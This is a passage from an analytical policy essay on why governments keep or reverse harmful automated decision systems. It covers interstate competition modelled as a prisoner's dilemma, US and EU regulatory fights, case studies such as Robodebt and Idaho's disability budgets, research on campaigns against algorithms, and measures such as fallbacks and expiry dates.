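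Competition between AI systems also offers some protection. Lin's chatbots could argue for either Harris or Trump, and a protest group can use the same models as a ministry. Companies' products also differ in how they lean. According to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), a Washington Post analysis found that ChatGPT often gave left-leaning arguments while Gemini usually presented both sides. Competition would help less when all the suppliers had the same interest, as they might on whether to tax AI companies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, its makers can still decide which positions it will argue for.

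They also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents. One of their experiments supports this. They gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. A group of benefit claimants that could never afford a team of fundraisers could still afford a chatbot.

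AI might help most at the start of a revolt, when people do not yet know that a system has wronged them. A person who gave a present-day chatbot her Robodebt letter and a year of payslips could probably have learned within minutes that the government had spread her wages over months when she had no job. The chatbot could then have drafted an appeal and listed the records to request. Lawyers could use AI to compare thousands of such letters and find the pattern much sooner than the Dutch parents' lawyers did.

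But AI cannot analyse what an agency keeps secret, so Idaho's participants would still have needed a lawsuit to find out how the state had set their budgets. A good appeal also achieves little if the government applies each ruling only to the person who appealed, as Australia's did. And a claimant who trusts an AI's wrong answer about a deadline may lose a case she should have won.

If AI made it easy to appeal government decisions, far more people would do it. Only a tiny fraction of Robodebt's victims reached the tribunal, and the government might have found it much harder to continue the scheme if a tenth of them had. A flood of appeals puts pressure on an agency even when journalists and voters are not paying attention. The agency could respond by correcting its decisions, hiring people to hear the appeals, or buying software to reject them.

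## Competition between states as a limit on reversal

Even if a government agrees with most voters that an AI system is harmful, it might resist their demands to remove it because it fears a rival government that uses AI more. If one country goes back to letting officials decide while another lets software decide in seconds, the first may fall behind in military power, wealth or influence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that keep strict human oversight will lose business to companies that hand control to AI, and that governments will face competitive pressure to reduce human involvement too. But an inefficient state can last for generations unless another one conquers it, while an inefficient company can go bankrupt within a year. The argument is therefore more convincing for armies than for welfare offices.

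### A two-country example

Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to keep people making official decisions (restraint) or hand those decisions to AI (automation). If both choose restraint, each scores 3 points. A country that automates loses 1 point because its citizens have less control over their government. If only one automates, it also gains 2 points from its lead, and the other loses 2 by falling behind.

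| | B chooses restraint | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses restraint** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A automates** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Both countries would rather have mutual restraint (3 each) than mutual automation (2 each). But if B chooses restraint, A can raise its score from 3 to 4 by automating. If B automates, A can raise its score from 1 to 2 by automating too. B faces the same choice, so both automate and each scores 2 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

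Now suppose both countries have automated, and people in A revolt and demand that humans make the decisions again. If A reverses and B does not, A's score falls from 2 to 1. A's leaders could sincerely tell the protesters that reversal would harm the country, although the people of both countries would be better off if both governments reversed.

This result depends on the software working well. Suppose instead that its errors cost the country using it 2 points, through wrong decisions, lawsuits and compensation:

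| | B chooses restraint | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses restraint** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 2 |
| **A automates** | A 2, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

A now does better with restraint whatever B does, scoring 3 instead of 2 or 1 instead of 0, so there is no longer a dilemma. A country that has already automated would gain by reversing, even if its rival did not.

If e is the cost of errors, automating changes a country's score by:

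2 − 1 − e = 1 − e

The 2 represents the advantage over the rival, and the 1 represents the loss of public control. Automation is worthwhile only if e is less than 1. Robodebt is an example of a system that cost the government more than it gained, and Australia would not have fallen behind any rival by stopping it in 2017.

Unreliability may not protect human decision-making for long, because e falls as AI improves, and the dilemma then returns. The tables also treat each country as a single person, but the leaders who choose a system may not suffer from its mistakes. Suppose e is 2, but a leader counts only a quarter of it because the errors mostly affect people who vote for somebody else or cannot vote. The leader then sees a gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and automates, although the country as a whole loses a point.

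### American attempts to override state laws

American politicians have used competition with China mainly as an argument against AI regulation by individual US states. The constitution allows Congress to override state laws with federal ones.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI and automated decision systems for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Senators objected on several grounds, including children's safety and states' rights. Many may therefore have believed that the United States was in a race with China and still thought that winning it did not justify the moratorium.

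By November 2025, Republican leaders in the House were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Trump declared in a post that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung, 2026), and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily. Congress left pre-emption out of the defence bill.

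Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, again citing a race with adversaries. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that federal rules could override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override such laws.

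Colorado's law mattered more than most for automated decisions because it would have regulated AI used in important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing and essential government services. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice and, according to EPIC, removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably contributed, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law once after businesses objected.

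Congress has moved towards a compromise. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers feared losing their power to deal with AI's worst effects.

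The two representatives' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed making federal law a minimum, so that states could keep stricter rules. At the start of December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The Democrats were about to take control of the House after midterms in which opposition to data centres had helped them.

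Under either proposal, a state legislature could still take AI out of its welfare offices. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules on the AI they buy, and Trump's order told officials to leave states' own purchase and use of AI out of the pre-emption law they were to draft for Congress. Politicians have cited competition with China to protect AI companies from state rules, but nobody seems to have argued that a state such as Idaho must automate its disability budgets to compete.

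### The European Union's delay

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has detailed rules for "high-risk" uses, which include many public decisions. These uses include deciding who receives or loses a benefit, admitting and grading students, and some work in policing, asylum and the courts. A person must be able to override or stop a high-risk system, and public bodies must assess how it could affect people's rights before they use it. Both requirements would make it easier to challenge a system like the Dutch tax authority's risk model, although a simple calculation such as Robodebt's averaging might not count as AI.

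These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses like those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The effect will last longer for some public bodies, which have until 2 August 2030 to bring existing systems into line with the law. The delay did not move that date, but more systems now count as existing. Under the original timetable, a benefits office that started using a risk model in November 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. It will now have more than two and a half years, provided the model's design does not change significantly.

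The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, calls the member states' delays "an even more substantial factor". Governments that were slow to appoint regulators thus helped create the reason for postponing rules that would apply to their own agencies.

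Competitiveness was the political reason. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites a report by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warning that heavy regulation could hold back EU companies "compared to other blocs". When member states gave final approval in June 2026, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

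The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year, which is at most about 0.001% of the EU's annual output of roughly €18 trillion. The estimate covers only administrative costs, not the value of useful products that companies would have abandoned because of the rules. A full impact assessment might have estimated that loss, but the Commission did not carry out a separate one because it considered the changes technical.

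The competition argument also applies better to companies than to public bodies. A European firm that sells medical software competes with American and Chinese firms, whereas a Dutch benefits office does not compete with a foreign one for claimants. But the AI Act puts both under the same high-risk rules, so a delay meant largely to help businesses also postponed protections for people who deal with the state. Businesses had asked for a later date, while campaign groups and members of the public who answered the consultation opposed it. Few other people are likely to have noticed, since a change to a regulation's starting date does little to mobilise the public.

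*Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) compared policy documents from the United States, the EU and China. American officials worried mostly about falling behind in innovation, European ones about a lack of public trust, and Chinese ones about threats to stability. Since 2024, however, all three governments have put more weight on innovation and less on precaution. This could be because each was responding to the others, but it could also be because the same companies lobbied all three, or because officials everywhere became more impressed by what AI could do.

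### Which decisions rivalry affects

Competition matters most where a rival can use a country's slowness against it. If an enemy's drones choose targets in a fraction of a second, an army that waits for an officer to approve each shot may lose the battle. An intelligence service that reads intercepted messages by hand will miss things that a rival's software finds. A hacker with AI can find and exploit a software flaw before a human defender has read the warning. Concern about such attacks has already affected American legislation. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, motivated her to support the June draft.

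School grades and benefits are different, because no foreign power gains when an English teacher grades a pupil or a caseworker in Indiana reads a claim. Cheaper administration could have an indirect effect by leaving more money for other things, including weapons, but the sums are usually modest. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, or A$340 million a year, when Australia was spending about A$32 billion a year on defence. Even if the savings had been real and the government had spent them all on the armed forces, the defence budget would have grown by about 1%.

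Officials in the earlier cases gave domestic reasons for automating, such as saving money or catching fraud. A government that refuses to return decisions in those areas to humans is more likely to be worried about its budget than about a foreign rival.

A government that says it wants to lead the world in AI also does not necessarily automate its own offices. Mark and Morison describe a 2025 British government plan to make the country a world leader in AI. A National Audit Office survey published in 2024 found that only 37% of the 87 government bodies that responded were using AI, although about 70% were testing or planning it. Financial and practical problems had slowed them down. The survey is old given how fast AI changes, but it suggests that ordinary administrative constraints can outweigh rivalry between states in routine work.

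The law often reflects these differences. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the delay did not affect them. A country can also reverse automation in one area and keep it in another. It can withdraw a benefits algorithm, for example, without weakening its military. A demand to stop building data centres or ban AI altogether is harder to separate from defence, because armies and companies rely on much of the same hardware and many of the same models.

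### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department cited China as one reason for rejecting limits on its use of AI. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the department but did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Emil Michael, the under secretary who spoke for the department in the dispute, said in a television interview that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing.

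Anthropic refused to drop its conditions. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Anthropic challenged the government in court.

The department maintained that law and policy already restricted both uses. If so, Anthropic's conditions would have added little to those restrictions at the time, and Michael's point about China concerned what the military might need later. His point is reasonable because a country cannot know which weapons its rivals will have in five years, and it may not have time to renegotiate a contract during a war.

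The department also had an argument that did not depend on China, which was that an elected government, rather than one of its suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. But this is a reason for Congress to set the limits, not to have none. Voters can replace members of Congress who set bad limits, but they have no say over the terms of a private contract.

The case involved a company, not a popular revolt, so it is only indirect evidence of how a government would treat protesters. Still, a government that punished a supplier for insisting on two exceptions would probably resist a public demand to remove AI from the armed forces altogether.

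### Escaping the dilemma

Countries could agree to mutual restraint, which is the best joint outcome in the first table. In November 2024, Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is narrow and has no inspections, but it shows that rivals can agree on a limit when both fear the same accident. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature two months earlier, covers public authorities more broadly and requires remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate. However, it lets governments exempt national security, and China has not joined.

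An agreement is more likely to last if each side can detect cheating. Suppose both countries in the first table promise restraint, but A secretly automates. A scores 4 points a year instead of 3 until B notices. Once B finds out and automates too, A scores 2 a year instead of 3. If B needs one year to discover the cheating, A is worse off overall from the third year. If B needs ten years, A stays ahead until the twentieth year, long after most leaders have left office.

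Cheating would be hard to detect. Inspectors can visit a missile silo, but software is easy to copy and hide. A ministry could truthfully report that a person signs every decision even if its staff approve whatever the computer proposes, as Dutch grants officers once did. This problem matters least in routine administration, where a country gains little from a secret lead, so its government can restore human decisions without waiting for other countries to do the same.

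Another reply is that restraint can be an advantage. Niestadt cites researchers who argue that the AI Act provides "guardrails, not barriers" and could increase public trust and give companies the legal certainty to innovate. Restraint in government could bring similar benefits. People who expect fair treatment may be more willing to pay taxes, share accurate information and serve in the army, and foreign companies may prefer to invest where they can challenge an official decision. In the example, such a benefit, if worth more than 1 point, would remove the dilemma even if the software made no mistakes.

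The researchers argue for this effect but have not measured it, and a reliable automated system might earn trust too. The advantage would also shrink if Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments will come to need less cooperation from their citizens, because governments would then gain less from being trusted.

Leaders may also cite competition to avoid accountability, because an appeal to national survival makes critics look naive or disloyal and the public usually cannot check what a rival is doing. One way to test the claim is to ask what a rival would gain from the specific limit people want. If an officer had to approve every response to a cyberattack, the state could lose valuable seconds. But letting people appeal against benefit decisions, or publishing the tribunal's rulings on those appeals, would not help a rival state. Australia, for example, could have published its tribunal's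 rulings against Robodebt without giving any foreign government an advantage.

This test is hardest to apply in defence and intelligence, where the competition argument is strongest and governments have good reasons for secrecy. In these areas, voters must rely on people who can see the evidence, such as judges or members of a parliamentary committee with security clearance. Those people need enough technical help to judge whether a rival state is ahead, and enough independence to contradict a minister who wrongly claims that it is.

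## What the cases share and who gained control

Fear of foreign rivals played little part in the administrative cases, yet governments took from four days to more than six years to withdraw systems that were harming people.

| Case | Time from first harm to reversal | What forced it | Fallback | Who decided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam algorithm | 4 days | Protests, legal threats and Scotland's retreat | Teachers' grades already on file | The same minister |
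| Boston's school timetable | 16 days after approval, before any harm | Parents and city councillors | The old timetable | The same appointed committee |
| US humanities grants | 13 months | A federal court | Grants that experts had already assessed | The same agency, under the same president |
| Indiana's remote welfare system | About 2 years | Complaints, federal pressure and the contractor's failures | Local offices | Local caseworkers, under the same governor |
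| Michigan's fraud findings | About 2 years | Legal challenges | Review by a reduced staff | The same agency |
| Robodebt | More than 4 years | Federal Court cases | Checks by staff | The same government, until the 2022 election |
| Idaho's disability budgets | Nearly 5 years | A federal court | Each person's highest earlier budget | The same department, under court supervision |
| SyRI | About 6 years | A district court | Ordinary investigations | Parliament, which later passed a similar law |
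| Dutch childcare risk model | More than 6 years | A backlog of complaints, then privacy law | Checks by staff | The same tax authority |

The times are approximate. Nobody knows when either Dutch system first harmed someone, so the times in those rows start from the year each system began. Idaho's participants got some relief earlier because the court restored their old budgets during the lawsuit.

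Protest worked within weeks only in England and Boston, where a large group learned of the decision at the same time and officials had an acceptable alternative with little downside for them. Courts or lawsuits ended five of the other seven systems.

Whether a government used its fallback seems to depend more on what it would lose by doing so than on whether staff could do the work. Australia had a fallback throughout Robodebt, but using it meant losing budgeted savings, whereas England's ministers gave up nothing comparable.

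### Evidence from larger samples

Three studies have looked at more than these nine well-known cases, which could easily suggest a false pattern. Pi and colleagues collected 87 candidate disputes from news reports, a public database of AI incidents and two earlier academic studies. They kept those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organization, and stopped adding cases when they no longer learned anything from new ones. Their final 43 cases include disputes over company products and military contracts as well as government systems.

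Five factors repeatedly affected the outcome:

- People could point to tangible harm and trace it to somebody's decision.
- They formed coalitions and attracted public attention.
- The organization could afford to give in and had an alternative it could easily adopt.
- A court or regulator had the power to enforce a remedy.
- Campaigners framed the dispute in a way that opened a route to change, as Idaho's participants did by arguing about fair procedure when they could not see the formula.

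Pi and colleagues argue that strength in one of these cannot make up for weakness in another. A large coalition could not replace an enforceable law, and clear proof of harm achieved little if the organization had no alternative. Proof mattered most at the start of a dispute, and enforcement after the campaigners had won.

The study highlights four disputes that ended in the year they began. They concerned England's A levels, Stanford's vaccine algorithm, the American eating-disorder chatbot, and Lee-Luda, a South Korean chatbot that produced hate speech. In each, the harm was immediate and the alternative was easy to adopt. This fits the table, but only the A levels involved a government decision, and a company can switch off a chatbot without deciding who should receive a benefit.

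Other disputes were also short. An appendix lists thirteen that ended within the year. Three of them, including an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, brought no real change, so a dispute can be short because the campaign failed.

An earlier study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), covered 40 campaigns against algorithms. In 24 of them, at least one organization abandoned the algorithm, usually by choice. When a court or regulator forced the decision, it took much longer, and Idaho's participants needed 2,000 hours of lawyers' time. Organizations abandoned consumer products faster than systems they used on people who might not know about them. Systems that other procedures depended on were harder to remove, and some officials had to train human assessors quickly after a court ruled against their software.

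These findings agree with those of Pi and colleagues, who drew many of their cases from this study, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Johnson and colleagues also found that organizations that gave up an algorithm seldom repaired the harm it had done, and most did not review its past decisions. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, but hundreds of others in a similar position received no compensation. A product could also survive after a customer dropped it. PredPol, which sold crime-prediction software, changed its name a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, and another company later acquired its technology.

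Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked only at government systems. They found 61 that authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned in advance. About half were already in use. The researchers recorded every factor that influenced each decision, so a case could count several times:

| Factor | Cases |
|---|---|
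| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticized it or people protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Someone took legal action | 19 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |

Nine of the 19 legal actions were bans passed by city councils, so the courts' share is smaller than it appears. The counts cannot show which factor was decisive, but they suggest that officials' own doubts matter at least as much as protest. An agency can act on such doubts before the public is angry, provided it still employs people who can tell when the software is wrong.

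None of these studies can show how likely a revolt is to succeed. Redden and colleagues included only systems that authorities had stopped or banned, and the other two teams could study only disputes that had left a public record. Suppose that 100 government systems seriously harm people. Victims of 20 manage to start public campaigns, 12 of which succeed, and nobody challenges the other 80 systems. A researcher who collects the campaigns will find a success rate of 60%, the same as the 24 out of 40 in Johnson's study, but governments will have withdrawn only 12% of the harmful systems.

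The samples also miss agencies that quietly dropped a bad system before anyone complained, so the true rate could be higher than in this example. To measure it, researchers would need a complete list of systems and to follow every one. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers, but a register as incomplete as the Dutch one would not be enough.

### People whom a majority can overlook

A harmful system is especially likely to escape challenge if it works well for most people, which is the danger of what Anastasopoulos calls "automated majoritarianism". Software that learns from past cases works best for people whose cases resemble many earlier ones. Anastasopoulos adds in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* that such tools can obscure who is responsible.

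Suppose officials decide a million claims a year and get 94% right, whatever the claimant's circumstances. Software would get 98% right for the 950,000 people in ordinary circumstances, but only 60% right for the 50,000 in unusual ones.

| | Officials' wrong decisions | Software's wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 57,000 | 19,000 |
| Unusual claims | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | 39,000 |

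The software makes fewer mistakes overall, so a minister could honestly defend it and most voters could reasonably agree. But a person with an unusual claim is now almost seven times as likely to get a wrong decision. If officials decided the unusual claims and software decided the rest, the total number of mistakes would fall to 22,000. The agency would then have to recognize unusual claims when they arrived and keep enough skilled staff to decide them.

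In his interview with Gultasli, Anastasopoulos proposes that officials make every important decision and treat the software's prediction as one piece of information in the file. He doubts that governments under pressure to cut costs will pay for this.

The law may not protect the people whom the majority overlooks. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that most discrimination laws cover particular characteristics, such as skin colour, but AI can sort people into new categories that match none of them. Someone whom an AI system rates as risky because of an odd combination of address and working hours may have no claim under these laws and no way to find others in the same category.

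Public anger can also end a system that was meant to help a minority. To reduce inequalities, New Zealand's health service ranked patients for surgery using a score that took ethnicity into account. Critics called this discriminatory. A review found the score ethically justifiable, but in August 2024 the service said it would drop the score and put clinical need first. People can reasonably disagree about whether ethnicity should affect a waiting list, but the patients who had benefited from the score were too few to protect it by voting.

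Other people cannot vote in the country whose software affects them. Canada, for example, uses a triage system for temporary visa applications from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer must still decide whether to admit them, and only an officer can refuse an application. Officers do not see the system's rules or analysis, to keep these from influencing their decisions.

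This is a fairly cautious design, and the immigration department itself judged that it had "little to no impact" on people's rights. But it mainly speeds up simple applications, while people with complicated ones still wait. Das and colleagues studied Reddit discussions where applicants compared waiting times and tried to guess how much money they needed in the bank. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth. We can't tell from such posts whether the software made anyone wait longer. It may have shortened the wait for difficult cases by giving officers more time for them.

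If the system did cause delays, applicants could not punish the minister at an election. Relatives, employers and universities in Canada might complain for them, and an applicant can ask the Federal Court to review a refusal. Someone with no Canadian connections and little money would find it very hard to get help from either source.

### Who held power after the reversal

In most of the table's cases, control stayed with the ministers or agencies that had introduced the system. Professionals gained some power in England, where teachers decided grades while there were no exams, and in Indiana, where caseworkers again decided who was eligible. Idaho's department kept its role, but Pi and colleagues report that the court appointed a special master in 2025 to oversee it. Australian voters replaced their government, but more than two years after it had stopped averaging incomes.

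DOGE's use of AI increased the power of a single leader. Trump could claim that his election gave him all the authority he needed. Under plebiscitary rule, voters choose or approve a leader, who then governs with little interference until the next vote. Anastasopoulos expects AI to strengthen leaders like this because they can choose software that follows their preferences more closely than officials would. They also no longer need the officials' cooperation. He warns that populists who campaign against technology often work with its developers once in office.

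The philosopher Philip Pettit, quoted in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), argues that a democratic state requires "a system of collective control in which individuals equally share". Plebiscitary rule meets this standard only on election day, once every few years. Between elections the leader has nearly all the control, and a member of a permanent minority may never have any.

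A right of appeal gives a person affected by a decision some control without the support of a majority. But each appeal applies to one decision, and Robodebt's managers obeyed each ruling while ignoring the reason for it. An appeal protects other people only if the ruling is public and the agency must follow it in similar cases. People also need enough money or legal help to appeal.

Legislators can control a system as a whole by requiring their approval before an agency uses it. In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, its elected council, voted 8 to 1 to ban city agencies from using facial recognition and to require approval for new surveillance tools. This kept the police from coming to depend on a new tool before anyone had debated it. But in March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police adopt surveillance tools and seek approval within a year. Refusing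 a tool is much harder at that point, because officers may already have used it for months. The voters were entitled to make this change, but it weakened their own representatives' control over the police.

A citizens' assembly is a way to find out what ordinary people think after they have studied a question. Organizers choose the members by lot, usually to match the population in characteristics such as age and education. The members hear from experts, discuss the evidence and write recommendations. In early 2024 Belgium, which then chaired meetings of the EU's governments, brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends to discuss AI. The panel could only advise. It could influence later policy, but it met too late to shape the EU's AI Act, the most important European law on AI, because negotiators had agreed on the main terms in December 2023.

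Selection by lot does well on part of Pettit's standard because everyone eligible has a similar chance of a seat. But an assembly that can only advise has no control. It would have more power if legislators had to vote on its recommendations before an agency could start using a system. An assembly would be most useful for choices between competing goals, such as the weights in Boston's timetable, which parents never had a chance to discuss in detail.

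An assembly can also overlook small groups. If 1% of the population has a particular problem, a random assembly of 60 has about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of including nobody who has it. People with the problem would still need a right of appeal.

### Keeping reversal possible

Governments can make a system easier to withdraw by planning and budgeting for a fallback before anything goes wrong, as Johnson and colleagues recommend. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a month and a caseworker can decide 40. Having people handle 2% of the claims would take 50 caseworkers, but replacing the software with people overnight would take 2,500. The 50 could train others but could not do all the work themselves.

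The agency would therefore also need a temporary rule that left nobody worse off, such as continuing everyone's last payment. Idaho has protected its participants in a similar way for years, though imperfectly. New applicants have no earlier payment to continue, so the caseworkers could start with them.

Another measure is an expiry date on a system's authorization. When the authorization expires, supporters need a majority to continue the system, whereas opponents normally need one to stop it. Austin's licence-plate cameras ended when their authorization expired, but Denver's stayed on despite the council's vote.

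American surveillance law has had expiry dates for much longer, with mixed results. Congress let a power to collect business records lapse in March 2020. But it renewed Section 702, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, despite objections that the government also collected Americans' messages. An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to continue, but they may well do so, and they may have little choice if a benefits agency has no fallback.

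Access to the code and records lets outsiders find mistakes, preferably before the system harms anyone. Missouri published its new eligibility formula for certain Medicaid care before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate its effects on 1,200 patients. They found serious errors, and the state delayed the change. According to Pi and colleagues, Missouri had switched to the new formula by October 2024, and fewer people lost coverage than early projections had suggested. Corrections may have helped, or the projections may have been too pessimistic.

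Jordan, by contrast, refused to disclose the indicators it used to rank poor households for cash assistance. Human Rights Watch documented families the system had wrongly excluded, but the government was still using it in 2024. Missouri and Jordan differ too much for the comparison to prove that disclosure explains their different outcomes. But Missouri's critics could test the formula before anyone lost care, while Jordan's had to collect evidence from people who had already gone without assistance. An agency should also keep the data behind each decision, because otherwise it cannot correct past mistakes after it withdraws the software.

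Finally, an agency could rehearse a shutdown by turning the software off in one office for a week and having staff decide every claim. Hospitals do something similar when they practise working on paper in case their electronic records fail. In Indiana, the counties that had kept the old procedures probably made it easier to switch back, which indirectly supports the idea. But staff there were continuing familiar work, whereas a rehearsal would test whether people could return to work they had stopped doing. It would also show which records they could not open and which payments would be late. If the office could decide only a tenth of its claims, the agency would know roughly how many more people it had to train before a court or the public forced it to stop using the software.
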